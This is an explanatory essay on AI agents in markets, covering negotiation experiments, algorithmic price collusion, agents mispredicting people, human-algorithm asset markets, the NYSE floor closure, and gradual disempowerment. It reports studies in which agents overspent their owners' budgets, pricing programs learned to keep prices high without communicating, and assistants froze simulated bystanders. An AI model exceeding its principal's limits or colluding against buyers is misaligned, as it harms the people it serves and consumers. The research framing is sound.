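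Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed until they had filled in a survey. Anthropic then revealed that one of the Opus-only versions was real, and people brought in the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

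For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. In one case the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller in two versions of the market. The seller's Opus agent got $65 for it, and the Haiku agent got $38. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person. (Some of the price difference may reflect better choices of whom to deal with, not better haggling, but either way the owner benefits.)

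People could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

The owners also didn't seem to notice which agent they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. They had seen their results from all four versions by then, which nobody could do in a real market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The survey is fairly good evidence that the difference between the agents didn't strike people as unfair, but weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with so few people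 it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, looked at much larger purchases. Their agents negotiated over real electronics, vehicles and houses with real list prices. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model:

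| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B | 6.9% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers several times as much as buyers. One likely reason is that two strong agents settled only about 6% below the list price, so a buyer whose agent won no discount would overpay by little more than 6%. A seller's agent can concede much more, down to cost or below. The seller's loss is also worse than the percentages suggest, because they are based on price, not profit. Someone who paid $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit. People who mostly buy from companies therefore have less to lose from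 a weak agent than people who sell to them, for example by trading in a car.

Some agents also spent more than their instructions allowed. Qwen 7B went over its owner's budget in nearly 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6%, and the stronger models in 3% or fewer. Generous budgets led to higher prices even when agents stayed within them. Agents tended to accept any price they could afford, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. People might do well to give an agent a spending limit below what they are willing to pay.

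GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models are long out of date, and the cheapest agents of late 2026 will make fewer of these mistakes. But the price depends on how much better one side's agent is than the other's, and Project Deal found a substantial gap between two models released within months of each other. People with the least money may also be at the greatest disadvantage, if they use the cheapest agents.

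Neither experiment included people who bargained for themselves, but *Choose Your Agent* (2026) did. In it, 243 people traded in groups of three and decided at each turn whether to act for themselves or use an AI. Depending on the game, the AI advised them, coached them, or traded as their delegate. The largest share of people preferred the adviser (44%) and the smallest preferred the delegate (19%), yet the group's total gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in every version, but people with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and traded much as they would have without it.

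These gains were possible because the players could find trades that left several of them better off. When two agents haggle over the price of one bike, one agent's owner gains only what the other's owner loses, so better agents on both sides achieve little except perhaps a quicker deal, and even that isn't certain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took three rounds on average where ideally rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. After losses from delay were included, the agents achieved 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% for the ideal negotiators.

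Agents may help people most where people now have no bargaining power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal agents could widen social inequality, but points out that online platforms already have enormous power over their users and that agents could reduce this power. A person can't haggle with a large online shop today, so even a mediocre agent would be an improvement if the shop had to respond to it.

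### How programs keep prices high without talking

When sellers' programs learn to avoid competing, a good agent protects the buyer less, because every seller it approaches is expensive. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $30. Each day 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $50, each makes $1,000 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $49 gets all the customers and makes $1,900 that day. But if the other shop then drops to $31 for five days and the first matches it, each makes only $50 a day. The shop that cut its price first makes $2,150 over the six days, instead of the $6,000 it would have made if both had stayed at $50.

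A program that learns by trial and error, like the simulated share traders in Goldstein's experiments, can discover this. If it cuts its price and then has several days of low profit, it will lower its estimate of what a price cut earns, and will eventually stop cutting it. If both shops' programs learn this, the threat of a price war is enough to keep the kettle at $50.

Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, on the theory that human rivals can't sustain it without talking to each other. Programs that collude without communicating leave no such evidence.

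### What a human seller changes

Most markets still have some sellers who set their prices by hand, and they may be enough to stop AI agents from keeping prices high. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models the effect of one such seller. In each round, sellers name a price between zero and $1, and the cheapest makes the whole sale. Costs are zero, so full competition would push the price close to zero. At first every seller uses an AI agent, and none could earn more by switching to another strategy. Then one seller goes back to pricing by hand. The only assumption about this person is that, in the long run, they earn about as much as they would have with the best single fixed price.

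With ten sellers, the argument goes roughly as follows. The ten agents shared at most $1 a round, so a typical seller earned no more than 10 cents. Since no switch could pay, the person can't earn more than 10 cents after the switch either. Now suppose the other sellers had all charged more than 50 cents in over a fifth of the rounds. Someone who always charged 50 cents would have made the sale in those rounds and earned more than 10 cents on average. That would contradict the limit, so the others must have charged 50 cents or less at least four-fifths of the time. By the same reasoning, at least one of them must have charged 20 cents or less in half of the rounds. Putting together the limits for every possible price gives a maximum for the average market price with N sellers:

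(1 + ln N) / N dollars.

| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one person switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85 cents |
| 5 | 52 cents |
| 10 | 33 cents |
| 100 | 6 cents |

The price falls further if several people set prices by hand. It can be at most 41 cents with three people and at most 9 cents with five, regardless of how many agents there are or what strategies they use.

When a seller switches to pricing by hand in a market where agents set prices, customers get the whole benefit of the lower price. The seller earns no more than before and may earn less, because the other sellers' agents treat the lower price as a breach and start a price war. Sellers therefore have little financial reason to keep pricing by hand.

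The protection also has gaps. With only two sellers, as in a village with two petrol stations, the limit of 85 cents hardly restrains either of them, and earlier work had shown that high prices can persist in such markets. The price can also stay high with any number of sellers if the agents can tell which ones are human and adjust their strategies accordingly. Human sellers may not be difficult to identify, since a shop that changes its prices once a week is unlikely to be using a pricing agent.

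Real people also don't always price as the model assumes. A shopkeeper who copies the going rate would leave the agents' high price in place and profit from it. Laboratory results are mixed. Collina and colleagues cite experiments by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. But in experiments by Schauer and Schnurr, prices could be lower in markets that mixed people and programs than in markets with people alone, because the two kinds of seller had trouble coordinating. Customers may therefore pay the least while markets are mixed and the most once every seller uses a pricing agent.

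## When agents predict people wrongly, and people mispredict agents

Pricing agents that can tell which sellers are human can keep prices high because they predict those sellers well. People also lose when agents predict them badly. Suppose a buyer's agent gives every seller one minute to answer because it wrongly expects people to reply as quickly as sellers' agents, which answer in seconds. A person who would have said yes but reads the message an hour later loses the sale, and the buyer misses a bargain.

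One way to tell misprediction from deliberate exploitation is to ask what would happen if the agent understood people better. The seller who missed the message would get more time, but the traders whom the programs exploited in Goldstein's simulation would be no better off, since the programs already predicted them correctly.

### Why the error grows as people become scarce

An agent can make this mistake even if it knows exactly what people need. Imagine one that sells used furniture and has to decide how long to hold an offer open before moving on to the next buyer. Buyers' agents answer at once, while people need a day. The agent can't tell them apart, so it has to choose a single waiting time, x days, for everybody. The ideal x is 0 for a machine and 1 for a person, and the loss from each encounter, which both sides share, is the squared distance from the ideal. If a share s of the buyers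 are human, the average loss is

s(1 − x)² + (1 − s)x².

The average loss is smallest at x = s, where it equals s(1 − s). The loss with each person is then (1 − s)².

| Human share of buyers | Waiting time | Average loss | Loss with each machine | Loss with each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 4 hours 48 minutes | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 72 minutes | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.90 |

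As people go from half of the buyers to 5%, the average loss falls by about four-fifths, but the loss with each person more than triples. A company that watches only the average will think its agent is improving. Like the selling program that took volume for liquidity in 2010, the agent follows a rule that suits the usual case and fails in the unusual one. (Squaring the distance is a fairly mild assumption. With the plain distance, the agent would stop waiting for anyone as soon as people fell below half.)

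In the last row, people account for 95% of the remaining loss, but recognising them would save less than 0.05 per buyer, compared with 0.25 when half the buyers were human. The company therefore has less reason to fix the problem as it gets worse for people.

If the agent could tell people from machines, it would wait a day for people and not wait for machines, and the loss would disappear. But the seller could then charge people more, as American wholesalers give worse prices to some brokers' customers. A buyer who hides that they are human avoids that risk but loses the sofa after 72 minutes. A buyer who could ask for more time without giving a reason might avoid both the higher price and losing the sofa.

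### Agents that have only met themselves

The furniture agent at least has information about what people are like. An agent that has to learn this from experience may rarely encounter people. In the extreme case, called self-play, a program learns by playing huge numbers of games with copies of itself.

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it can work without any knowledge of people. In a contest, a program that overestimates its opponent does better than it planned. In one of the paper's examples, the program makes a cautious move that should earn 3 points, the person replies badly, and the program gets 7. But overestimating the person is dangerous when both players share a score. The program makes the move that would earn 8 points if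 the person replied perfectly, the person doesn't, and they end up with 1, the worst possible result.

Misprediction should therefore do people little harm in a market like India's equity derivatives, where one trader's gain is another's loss. If anything, an agent that overestimates people there takes less from them than it could. Misprediction should do more harm in sales, hiring and bargaining, where both sides can gain from a deal.

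Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as often as they can. Suppose one cook is a person standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the other is a program facing a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the best plan is for the person to add the onion and the program to deliver the soup, but the person will probably just pick up a dish. If the program predicts that the person will follow the best plan, it goes to get a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

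People are also slower cooks than programs, which lowers the score with any partner. To separate this effect from misprediction, the researchers recorded people playing together and built two programs that imitated them, each from a different half of the recordings. They trained a new program with one imitator and tested it with the other. It scored far higher than self-play programs did with the same partner, so slowness alone couldn't explain the self-play programs' poor results. With real people, the new program's advantage was smaller. It did better in most of the five kitchens, but the difference was clear in only some of them.

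In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but they can't get far without coordinating with some of the others. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a program called DORA, which had learned without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version, where players only compete. In the full game, it played poorly with anyone but its own copies.

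One remedy is to make the program pay for behaving unlike a person. It then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

expected result − λ × distance from human play,

where λ sets how much the distance matters. At zero the program ignores human habits, and at a very high value it copies people, mistakes included. Earlier research that the paper describes found that programs in between could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitators, and played much better.

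### Preparing agents for unfamiliar partners

Researchers have also tried training agents with a variety of artificial partners instead of human examples. This works only if the partners differ in the ways that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in the game Overcooked where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners that learn to maximise the score all make onion soup. A program trained with them encounters many ways of making onion soup but no partner with a different goal, so it disrupts the plans of a person who prefers tomato soup. A shopping agent trained with customers who always want the lowest price could fail in the same way with someone who would rather buy from a neighbour.

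*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained programs with partners that had deliberately different habits. In a test with 25 people, only one of four programs beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner. That program had been trained this way, and its margin was barely statistically significant.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, have since done better. They varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and trained their program to predict what would happen next in the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. Then 73 people played short games with it and five other programs in two kitchens. The new program scored highest, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in them. Players also rated it as more adaptable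 and less frustrating. (Plain self-play wasn't in this test, so we can't tell how far behind it would have been.)

The program had trained only with other programs. An agent can therefore work well with people without having encountered many of them, as long as its designers prepare it for partners unlike itself. In all these tests with people, though, the person was half of the team, so the program's score depended on predicting that person correctly. A company whose agent encounters people in 5% of its deals has much less to gain from such preparation.

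### What language models assume about people

Language models can mispredict what people will do, even though they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so ought to understand people better than a program that has only ever cooked with itself. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of five leading models with a large set of real human decisions. The models' predictions were too close to expected value theory, in which people always choose the option with the highest average payoff. For example, someone who followed this theory would turn down a certain $45 for an even chance of $100, because the gamble pays $50 on average, but many people would take the $45.

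People make a similar error about each other. When they infer what someone wants from their choices, they tend to assume those choices were rational, and the models drew much the same conclusions as people did. The models may therefore have learned what people believe about human behaviour rather than how people behave. An agent that assumes people are rational could easily insult a human seller with a low offer. However, all five models are more than two years old, and current ones may predict people better.

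How much these errors matter depends on how differently people and agents behave. In the furniture example the difference was a day, but if people answered as fast as machines, there would be no error. Two simulations from 2026 give some idea of how large the difference is in practice.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, filled simulated share markets with agents built on fourteen language models. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. The agents had this information, but bubbles still formed. Like human investors, they sold winning shares while holding on to losing ones, and they expected recent price movements to continue. But they acted on their forecasts much more consistently. Earlier studies of human investors found only a weak link between people's market expectations and what they buy. An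 agent that inferred trades from stated expectations would therefore predict other agents well but people badly.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers know more than customers about what the customers need, as with car repairs. Four sellers competed for four customers, all GPT-5.1 agents. Each customer had an even chance of a small or a big problem, and solving it was worth 10 to them. A big repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only small ones.

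Suppose customers can see which repair they got, so the seller has to charge the listed price for it. A seller who cares only about profit will then do whichever repair earns more:

| Price of small and big repair | Seller's profit on each | What the seller does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always does the small repair | 2 |

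The second seller looks cheaper but solves none of the big problems. The customers' agents considered how low the prices were but not what incentives those prices gave the seller, which left them open to fraud.

People also find this kind of market difficult, but in an earlier experiment they bought much less often than the agents did, paid more and spread their purchases across more sellers. Letting customers verify the repair, or remember which seller had cheated them, had less reliable effects among agents than among people, and often had the opposite effect. A seller's agent that had learned from agent customers might compete on price alone and never learn how to reassure a person who stays away for fear of being cheated.

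Neither simulation included people. Both studies compare agents with people from separate research, so some of the differences may come from the set-up. For example, real investors pay fees and get distracted, but the simulated agents don't. The simulations also can't show how quickly agents would adjust if some of their customers were human.

### When people expect a machine

People also have to guess how machines will behave, and these guesses can change a market even if no machine is in it. Several experiments have tested this with a share that pays a random dividend each round and becomes worthless after the last one. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015), the dividend averages 24 and there are 15 rounds, so the share is worth 360 at the start and loses 24 each round. Participants have these values on paper, yet in such markets the price still tends to climb far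 above the share's value and then crash. One explanation is that people overpay because they hope to sell to someone less rational. They may be less hopeful of finding such a buyer if they think the next one could be a machine.

Farjam and Kirchkamp told 72 participants, in markets of six, that an algorithm might be trading with them, and told 72 others that there was none. Neither set of markets contained one. A third group did trade with an algorithm, so that the announcement was honest. Prices stayed closer to the share's value where people thought an algorithm might be trading. The researchers estimate the reduction in mispricing at 15% to 44% of the average. The participants were all men and mostly students, so the effect may differ in size among other traders.

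Two other experiments found no such improvement: Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, and Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*. Their announcements differed from Farjam and Kirchkamp's, and so did what they told the comparison group:

| Experiment | What the announcement said | What the comparison group heard | Effect of the announcement on prices |
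|---|---|---|---|
| Farjam and Kirchkamp | An algorithm may take part; a picture of words describes it | No algorithm is taking part; same picture | Closer to the share's value |
| Angerer and colleagues | An algorithm may take part; its strategy is secret | Nothing about algorithms | Closer, but not significantly |
| Jacob Leal and Hanaki | An algorithm may take part; it either makes markets or manipulates prices | Nothing about algorithms | No improvement |

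These results conflict less than they seem to. Angerer and colleagues measured average mispricing of 0.428 without the announcement and 0.319 with it, a reduction of about a quarter, similar to what Farjam and Kirchkamp found. With only eight sessions of each kind, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the experiment neither confirms the effect nor rules it out. Prices in these markets were also below the assets' value on average, perhaps because participants could sell borrowed shares. If the announcement works by discouraging people from overpaying, there would have been little overpaying for it to prevent.

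The comparison groups also matter. People in Farjam and Kirchkamp's comparison group could be sure that everyone in the market was human. People who hear nothing about algorithms may still suspect that one is present, which would make them more like the group that heard the announcement.

People's beliefs about the algorithm probably matter most. Farjam and Kirchkamp had asked twelve earlier participants how they thought an algorithm would trade, and showed everyone a picture of the most common words in those answers, so the announcement matched what people already believed. Jacob Leal and Hanaki instead described one of two professional strategies, either market making or spoofing (placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them). People who heard about either strategy made first forecasts that were more erratic and further from the share's value, and they waited longer before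 placing an order. As Bao and colleagues note, the harmless market maker had much the same effect as the spoofer, so people may have been reacting more to an unfamiliar opponent than to a dangerous one.

### When the machine is really there

*It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in an Experimental Asset Market* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2013) compared the first price forecasts of people trading in groups of six with those of people who each faced five computer traders. The participants knew that the programs traded at the share's true value. The paper attributes half of the typical error in the all-human groups to uncertainty about other traders and half to people's own limited reasoning. Being outnumbered by machines made forecasting easier here because the machines were completely predictable.

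In an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt, described by Bao and colleagues, people trading in a prediction market did worse when they didn't know that a program was exploiting mismatched prices. When participants knew about the program, they bid more cautiously and prices were more accurate. When they didn't know, prices were less accurate than in a market without the program.

Knowing that machines are present doesn't always help. In an experiment that the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* summarises, participants could trade by hand and launch their own trading robots, and they knew that others could do the same. Robots were involved in roughly 67% to 80% of trades, according to Bao and colleagues. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading. The early rounds also had flash crashes and sudden price surges, which didn't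 occur under manual trading. The robots traded around target prices that their owners had chosen, so a participant who trusted them to be more rational than people would have been mistaken.

People could make the same mistake about AI agents. In Ouyang and Sui's simulated bubbles, the agents described chasing rising prices and riding the bubble in their written reasoning. Instructions discouraging these habits made the bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made the bubbles larger. A high price in a market full of agents may therefore reflect their owners' instructions, and someone who trusts the price because machines set it could overpay.

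## How people lose their place, and what is lost with them

Unlike someone who trusts a wrong price and overpays, most of the people who once traded on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange no longer take part in the market at all. Computers took over their work within about a decade. When the exchange sent the remaining floor traders home in March 2020, researchers could measure what the market lost without them.

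Marginalisation can mean a loss of presence (fewer people take part), function (machines do the work people used to do) or influence (people can no longer affect prices, rules or results). A customer who approves all of an AI agent's proposed trades without reading them is present but has almost no influence. A fund manager who chooses what to buy but lets a program place the orders has given up a function and kept the influence.

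People can lose their place because the work stops paying, as it does for the slow market maker who earns nothing in the model of sniping. They can also lose it because rules and equipment change to suit machines, or because machines send so many orders or messages that people's get lost among them. Some people hand the work over because they would rather not do it.

### What happened to the traders on the floor

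A broker with an order used to walk to the spot where the share traded and join the crowd around it. A trader named Polcari told Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013) that in that crowd "you could assess supply and demand, you could see it". A specialist then completed each trade by hand.

The work disappeared faster than the people. According to Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, the floor handled about 70% of the exchange's volume in the early 1990s, just over half at the start of 1999 and less than 10% by the middle of 2007. The number of brokers with seats had fallen by only about 40% at around that time, from 1,366 to 800, as Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports. The rest of the decline took longer:

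| Date | Number | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | about 5,000 | Everyone working on the floor |
| About 2000 | 3,000 | Everyone working on the floor |
| 2010 | about 1,500 | Everyone working on the floor |
| 2013 | 700 | Traders |
| 2023 | 300 | Members, down from 1,366 |

The figures for 2000 and 2010 come from the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). The peak and 2023 figures come from the exchange's archivist, Pete Asch, in Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days* (2023). Asch points out that most of the 5,000 were support staff, whom the members needed because every order was on paper. The counts don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many of those who left found other work in finance and how many ended up earning less. The job also changed for the brokers who stayed,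 who by 2010 were typing orders into handsets and watching the results.

Changes in rules and equipment caused much of this. From 2002 the exchange published its order book electronically, so people off the floor could see some of what a broker had learned by standing in the crowd. The floor's share of trading began to fall noticeably at about that time. A new federal rule then required other exchanges to respect a better price in New York only if a computer could accept it immediately, so a specialist's offer that took a few seconds to complete by hand was no longer protected. Partly for this reason, the exchange introduced its Hybrid market between October 2006 and January 2007, and raised its limit on automatically executed orders from 1,099 shares to a million.

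Two human roles survived. Designated market makers, who succeeded the specialists, must still keep trading orderly. They mostly use algorithms but can step in by hand, for example when the algorithm can't find an opening price for a share. Floor brokers handle large or awkward orders and pass on informal information about who might be willing to trade, which Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color* calls "color". Daniel Beunza, who spent years shadowing the exchange's traders, thinks removing them would be a mistake because people can make sense of situations that computers can't (FMG's *Daniel Beunza why floor trading should be preserved*). But the exchange's rules also gave the brokers privileges nobody else had, so their survival doesn't prove they were useful.

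### The closure of March 2020

On 23 March 2020, the exchange closed its floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. Market makers worked remotely, but floor brokers couldn't trade. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used the closure to test whether the people on the floor had made a difference.

Comparing New York shares before and after the closure would have been useless, because the pandemic was disrupting every market. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020) reports that average spreads rose by 53%. The researchers therefore compared shares listed in New York with similar ones on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. Suppose the average spread went from 4 to 9 basis points in New York and from 4 to 8 on Nasdaq. The pandemic would account for the 4 points that both groups share, and the floor for the remaining 1. (These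 numbers are invented.)

Spreads widened more in New York, and pricing errors, which are brief departures of a share's price from its underlying value, grew by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). That effect is small, since a 10-cent error would have become one of 10.2 to 10.6 cents. But the floor was by then a small part of the exchange, and the effect applied to everyone who traded those shares, including people who had never used a broker on the floor.

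The comparison removes the pandemic's effect only if the pandemic affected both groups equally. New York lists companies such as Boeing and General Motors, and if the pandemic made their prospects more uncertain than those of similar companies on Nasdaq, their spreads would have widened more even with the floor open. Hendershott and Moulton had found much the same thing in normal times, which is the best reason to believe the result anyway. They compared 500 New York shares with 500 on Nasdaq as the Hybrid market arrived. Within two months the floor's share of volume dropped from 15% to 11%, and trading costs and short-lived price swings increased relative to Nasdaq. Orders also executed faster, which many professional traders value. The Hybrid market changed other things besides the number of people involved, but the pandemic can't explain its effects, so the two studies don't share the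 same weakness.

### What the people knew

The floor reopened in two stages. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, came back on 26 May, and some of the market makers followed on 17 June. Because the market makers had been trading remotely all along, their return mainly changed whom they could talk to. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages to look for a mechanism, and concluded that people who meet in person share valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch also thinks it helps that clients can leave some decisions to a broker's judgement.

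The study's first version, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, put more emphasis on complexity. It reported that the closure did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine and therefore hardest to automate. The two explanations are compatible, since a broker who knows who wants to sell is most useful when the order book is a poor guide.

Such information depends on trust. Hendershott and Moulton describe how specialists could punish a broker who abused private information by telling that broker less or offering worse prices the next time. They cite a study by Battalio, Ellul and Jennings, which found that trading costs rose when the exchange moved shares to a different part of the floor and broke up these relationships. Costs took three months to return to their old level. Traders on an anonymous computer system can't punish abuse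 this way, because they don't know who was responsible.

The floor looks much less useful in the closing auction. Hu and Murphy (2020) explain in *Vestigial Tails?* that ordinary investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., while floor brokers could add or cancel orders until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange also left the brokers' orders out of its published auction forecasts until 3:55. While the floor was closed, the volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by almost a third. Nasdaq showed no such change, and the improvement in New York disappeared when the brokers returned.

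This contradicts Roesch, who includes auction quality among the things that got worse. The two studies measure different things, and Hu and Murphy suggest how both could be right. Some of the firms that benefited from privileged access to the auction were also market makers required to post narrow spreads during the day, so the privilege may have been a hidden payment for that service. In that case, investors gave up a fair auction for slightly cheaper trading at other times. The harm in the auction came from secrecy and a late deadline, and the exchange could have eliminated both while keeping the human participants.

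Algorithms replaced everything on the trading floor except conversation. AI agents can talk, so they might eventually replace that too. But customers will tell an agent about a large planned sale only if they can rely on it not to trade on the information or pass it on. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, and floor brokers in 2000 could have said the same about relationships. In Lyudvig (2026), *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, the deputy chief investment officer of the investment firm Acadian discusses an arrangement in which AI executes trades under human oversight.

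### Crowding outside finance

Outside finance, machines can crowd people out without taking their jobs. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a free software project has ten hours a week to review proposed changes, and each review takes half an hour. If 20 people each send in one change a week, they all get a review. If AI agents then send 180 more, and the volunteer can't tell which changes came from people and picks at random, only two of the 20 people get a review on average. The volunteer treats everyone alike, and the project may even improve if the agents' changes are good, but most of the people get no reply, which hurts beginners most because they learn from the replies.

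Good measurements of this effect on people are hard to find. Moltbook, a widely discussed social network for AI agents, is weak evidence of crowding because it was never a place for people to post. In online shopping, agents still place far too few orders to interfere with people.

People may first lose their place to other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. Something like this happened on the trading floor, where the remaining 300 members use computers to do what once took thousands. If the assistant does most of the thinking in a human-AI team, the people in it can lose influence over the work while still appearing to do it.

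Simulations show that an agent can also push people aside by treating them as an obstacle. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant helps one simulated user while a bystander moves around the same space. Some assistants could freeze the bystander in place. An assistant that tried to work out its user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements looked like noise that made the goal harder to infer. When the assistant instead tried to keep the user's options open, and expected the bystander to move at random, the share of cases in which the bystander lost power fell to 27%. More capable assistants weren't always worse. Because the bystanders were simulated too, the results don't measure how often this happens to people, but they suggest that it depends heavily on what designers tell an agent to aim for.

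### People who leave by choice

Many investors have stopped choosing shares and put their money in an index fund instead, which holds all the shares in an index, and they are better off for it. Most people who trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026).

The average active trader earns less than an index fund because active trading costs more. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. An index fund also earns the market's return before costs, so active traders as a group can't beat it, and they pay higher costs. Suppose the market returns 6% a year, the fund charges 0.1%, and active trading costs 1.5%. After 30 years, $10,000 in the fund has become about $55,800, while the average active trader has about $37,500.

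The same arithmetic applies if AI agents do the trading. One person's agent may beat the market, but active traders as a group, both people and agents, can't. Letting an agent pick shares is therefore quite different from putting money in an index fund, even though the customer stops trading in both cases.

Index investors do give something up, because the fund's managers usually vote for them at company meetings and the fund relies on other traders to keep prices sensible. But they still own the shares and can return to trading whenever they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes testing any delegation by whether people could take the work back in practice, not just whether they have the right to. They may be unable to if they have lost the knowledge or organisation they would need.

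Floor brokers returned to the New York Stock Exchange in 2020 after two months away. On the first day back, with a quarter of the brokers present, the type of order that only they can place made up 19.1% of the closing auction, compared with 32.9% normally. Ten days later the exchange announced that these orders had almost regained their former share (NYSE (2020)). The brokers still knew their jobs and their customers. After ten years away, many would have retired, and nobody would have trained their replacements.

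### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

One person can leave a market and still live well, because the rest of the economy runs on human work and spending. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if machines took over human roles everywhere, people could lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. Some of the six steps in their argument can be tested against the history of markets.

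Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. Stock markets, for example, serve savers well on most days but failed them in May 2010.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep these systems working for people. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is the systems' need for people. A café makes good coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. By contrast, governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens. The closing auction is a small example of the same kind of dependence. Hu and Murphy estimate that the brokers' special orders brought the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in fees in 2018. The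 exchange therefore had good reason to protect the brokers' privileges, even at other investors' expense.

The third and most important step in the argument is that a system that needs people less will serve them less. Stock exchanges replaced almost all of their human traders, yet trading became cheaper for savers. But the exchanges still needed savers' money, and savers could keep investing because they earned wages elsewhere. If AI replaced most human work, most savers would lose those wages. Exchanges therefore show that one industry can automate without serving its customers worse, but this doesn't refute the broader claim by Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns AI replacing human work across society.

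Evidence from markets supports the fourth step, that machines pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Sniping exploits a rule older than computers, but only machines could make sniping a large business. The fifth step is that failures spread, for instance when companies use their profits to influence laws and then use those laws to make more profit. We can't learn much about this step from one industry.

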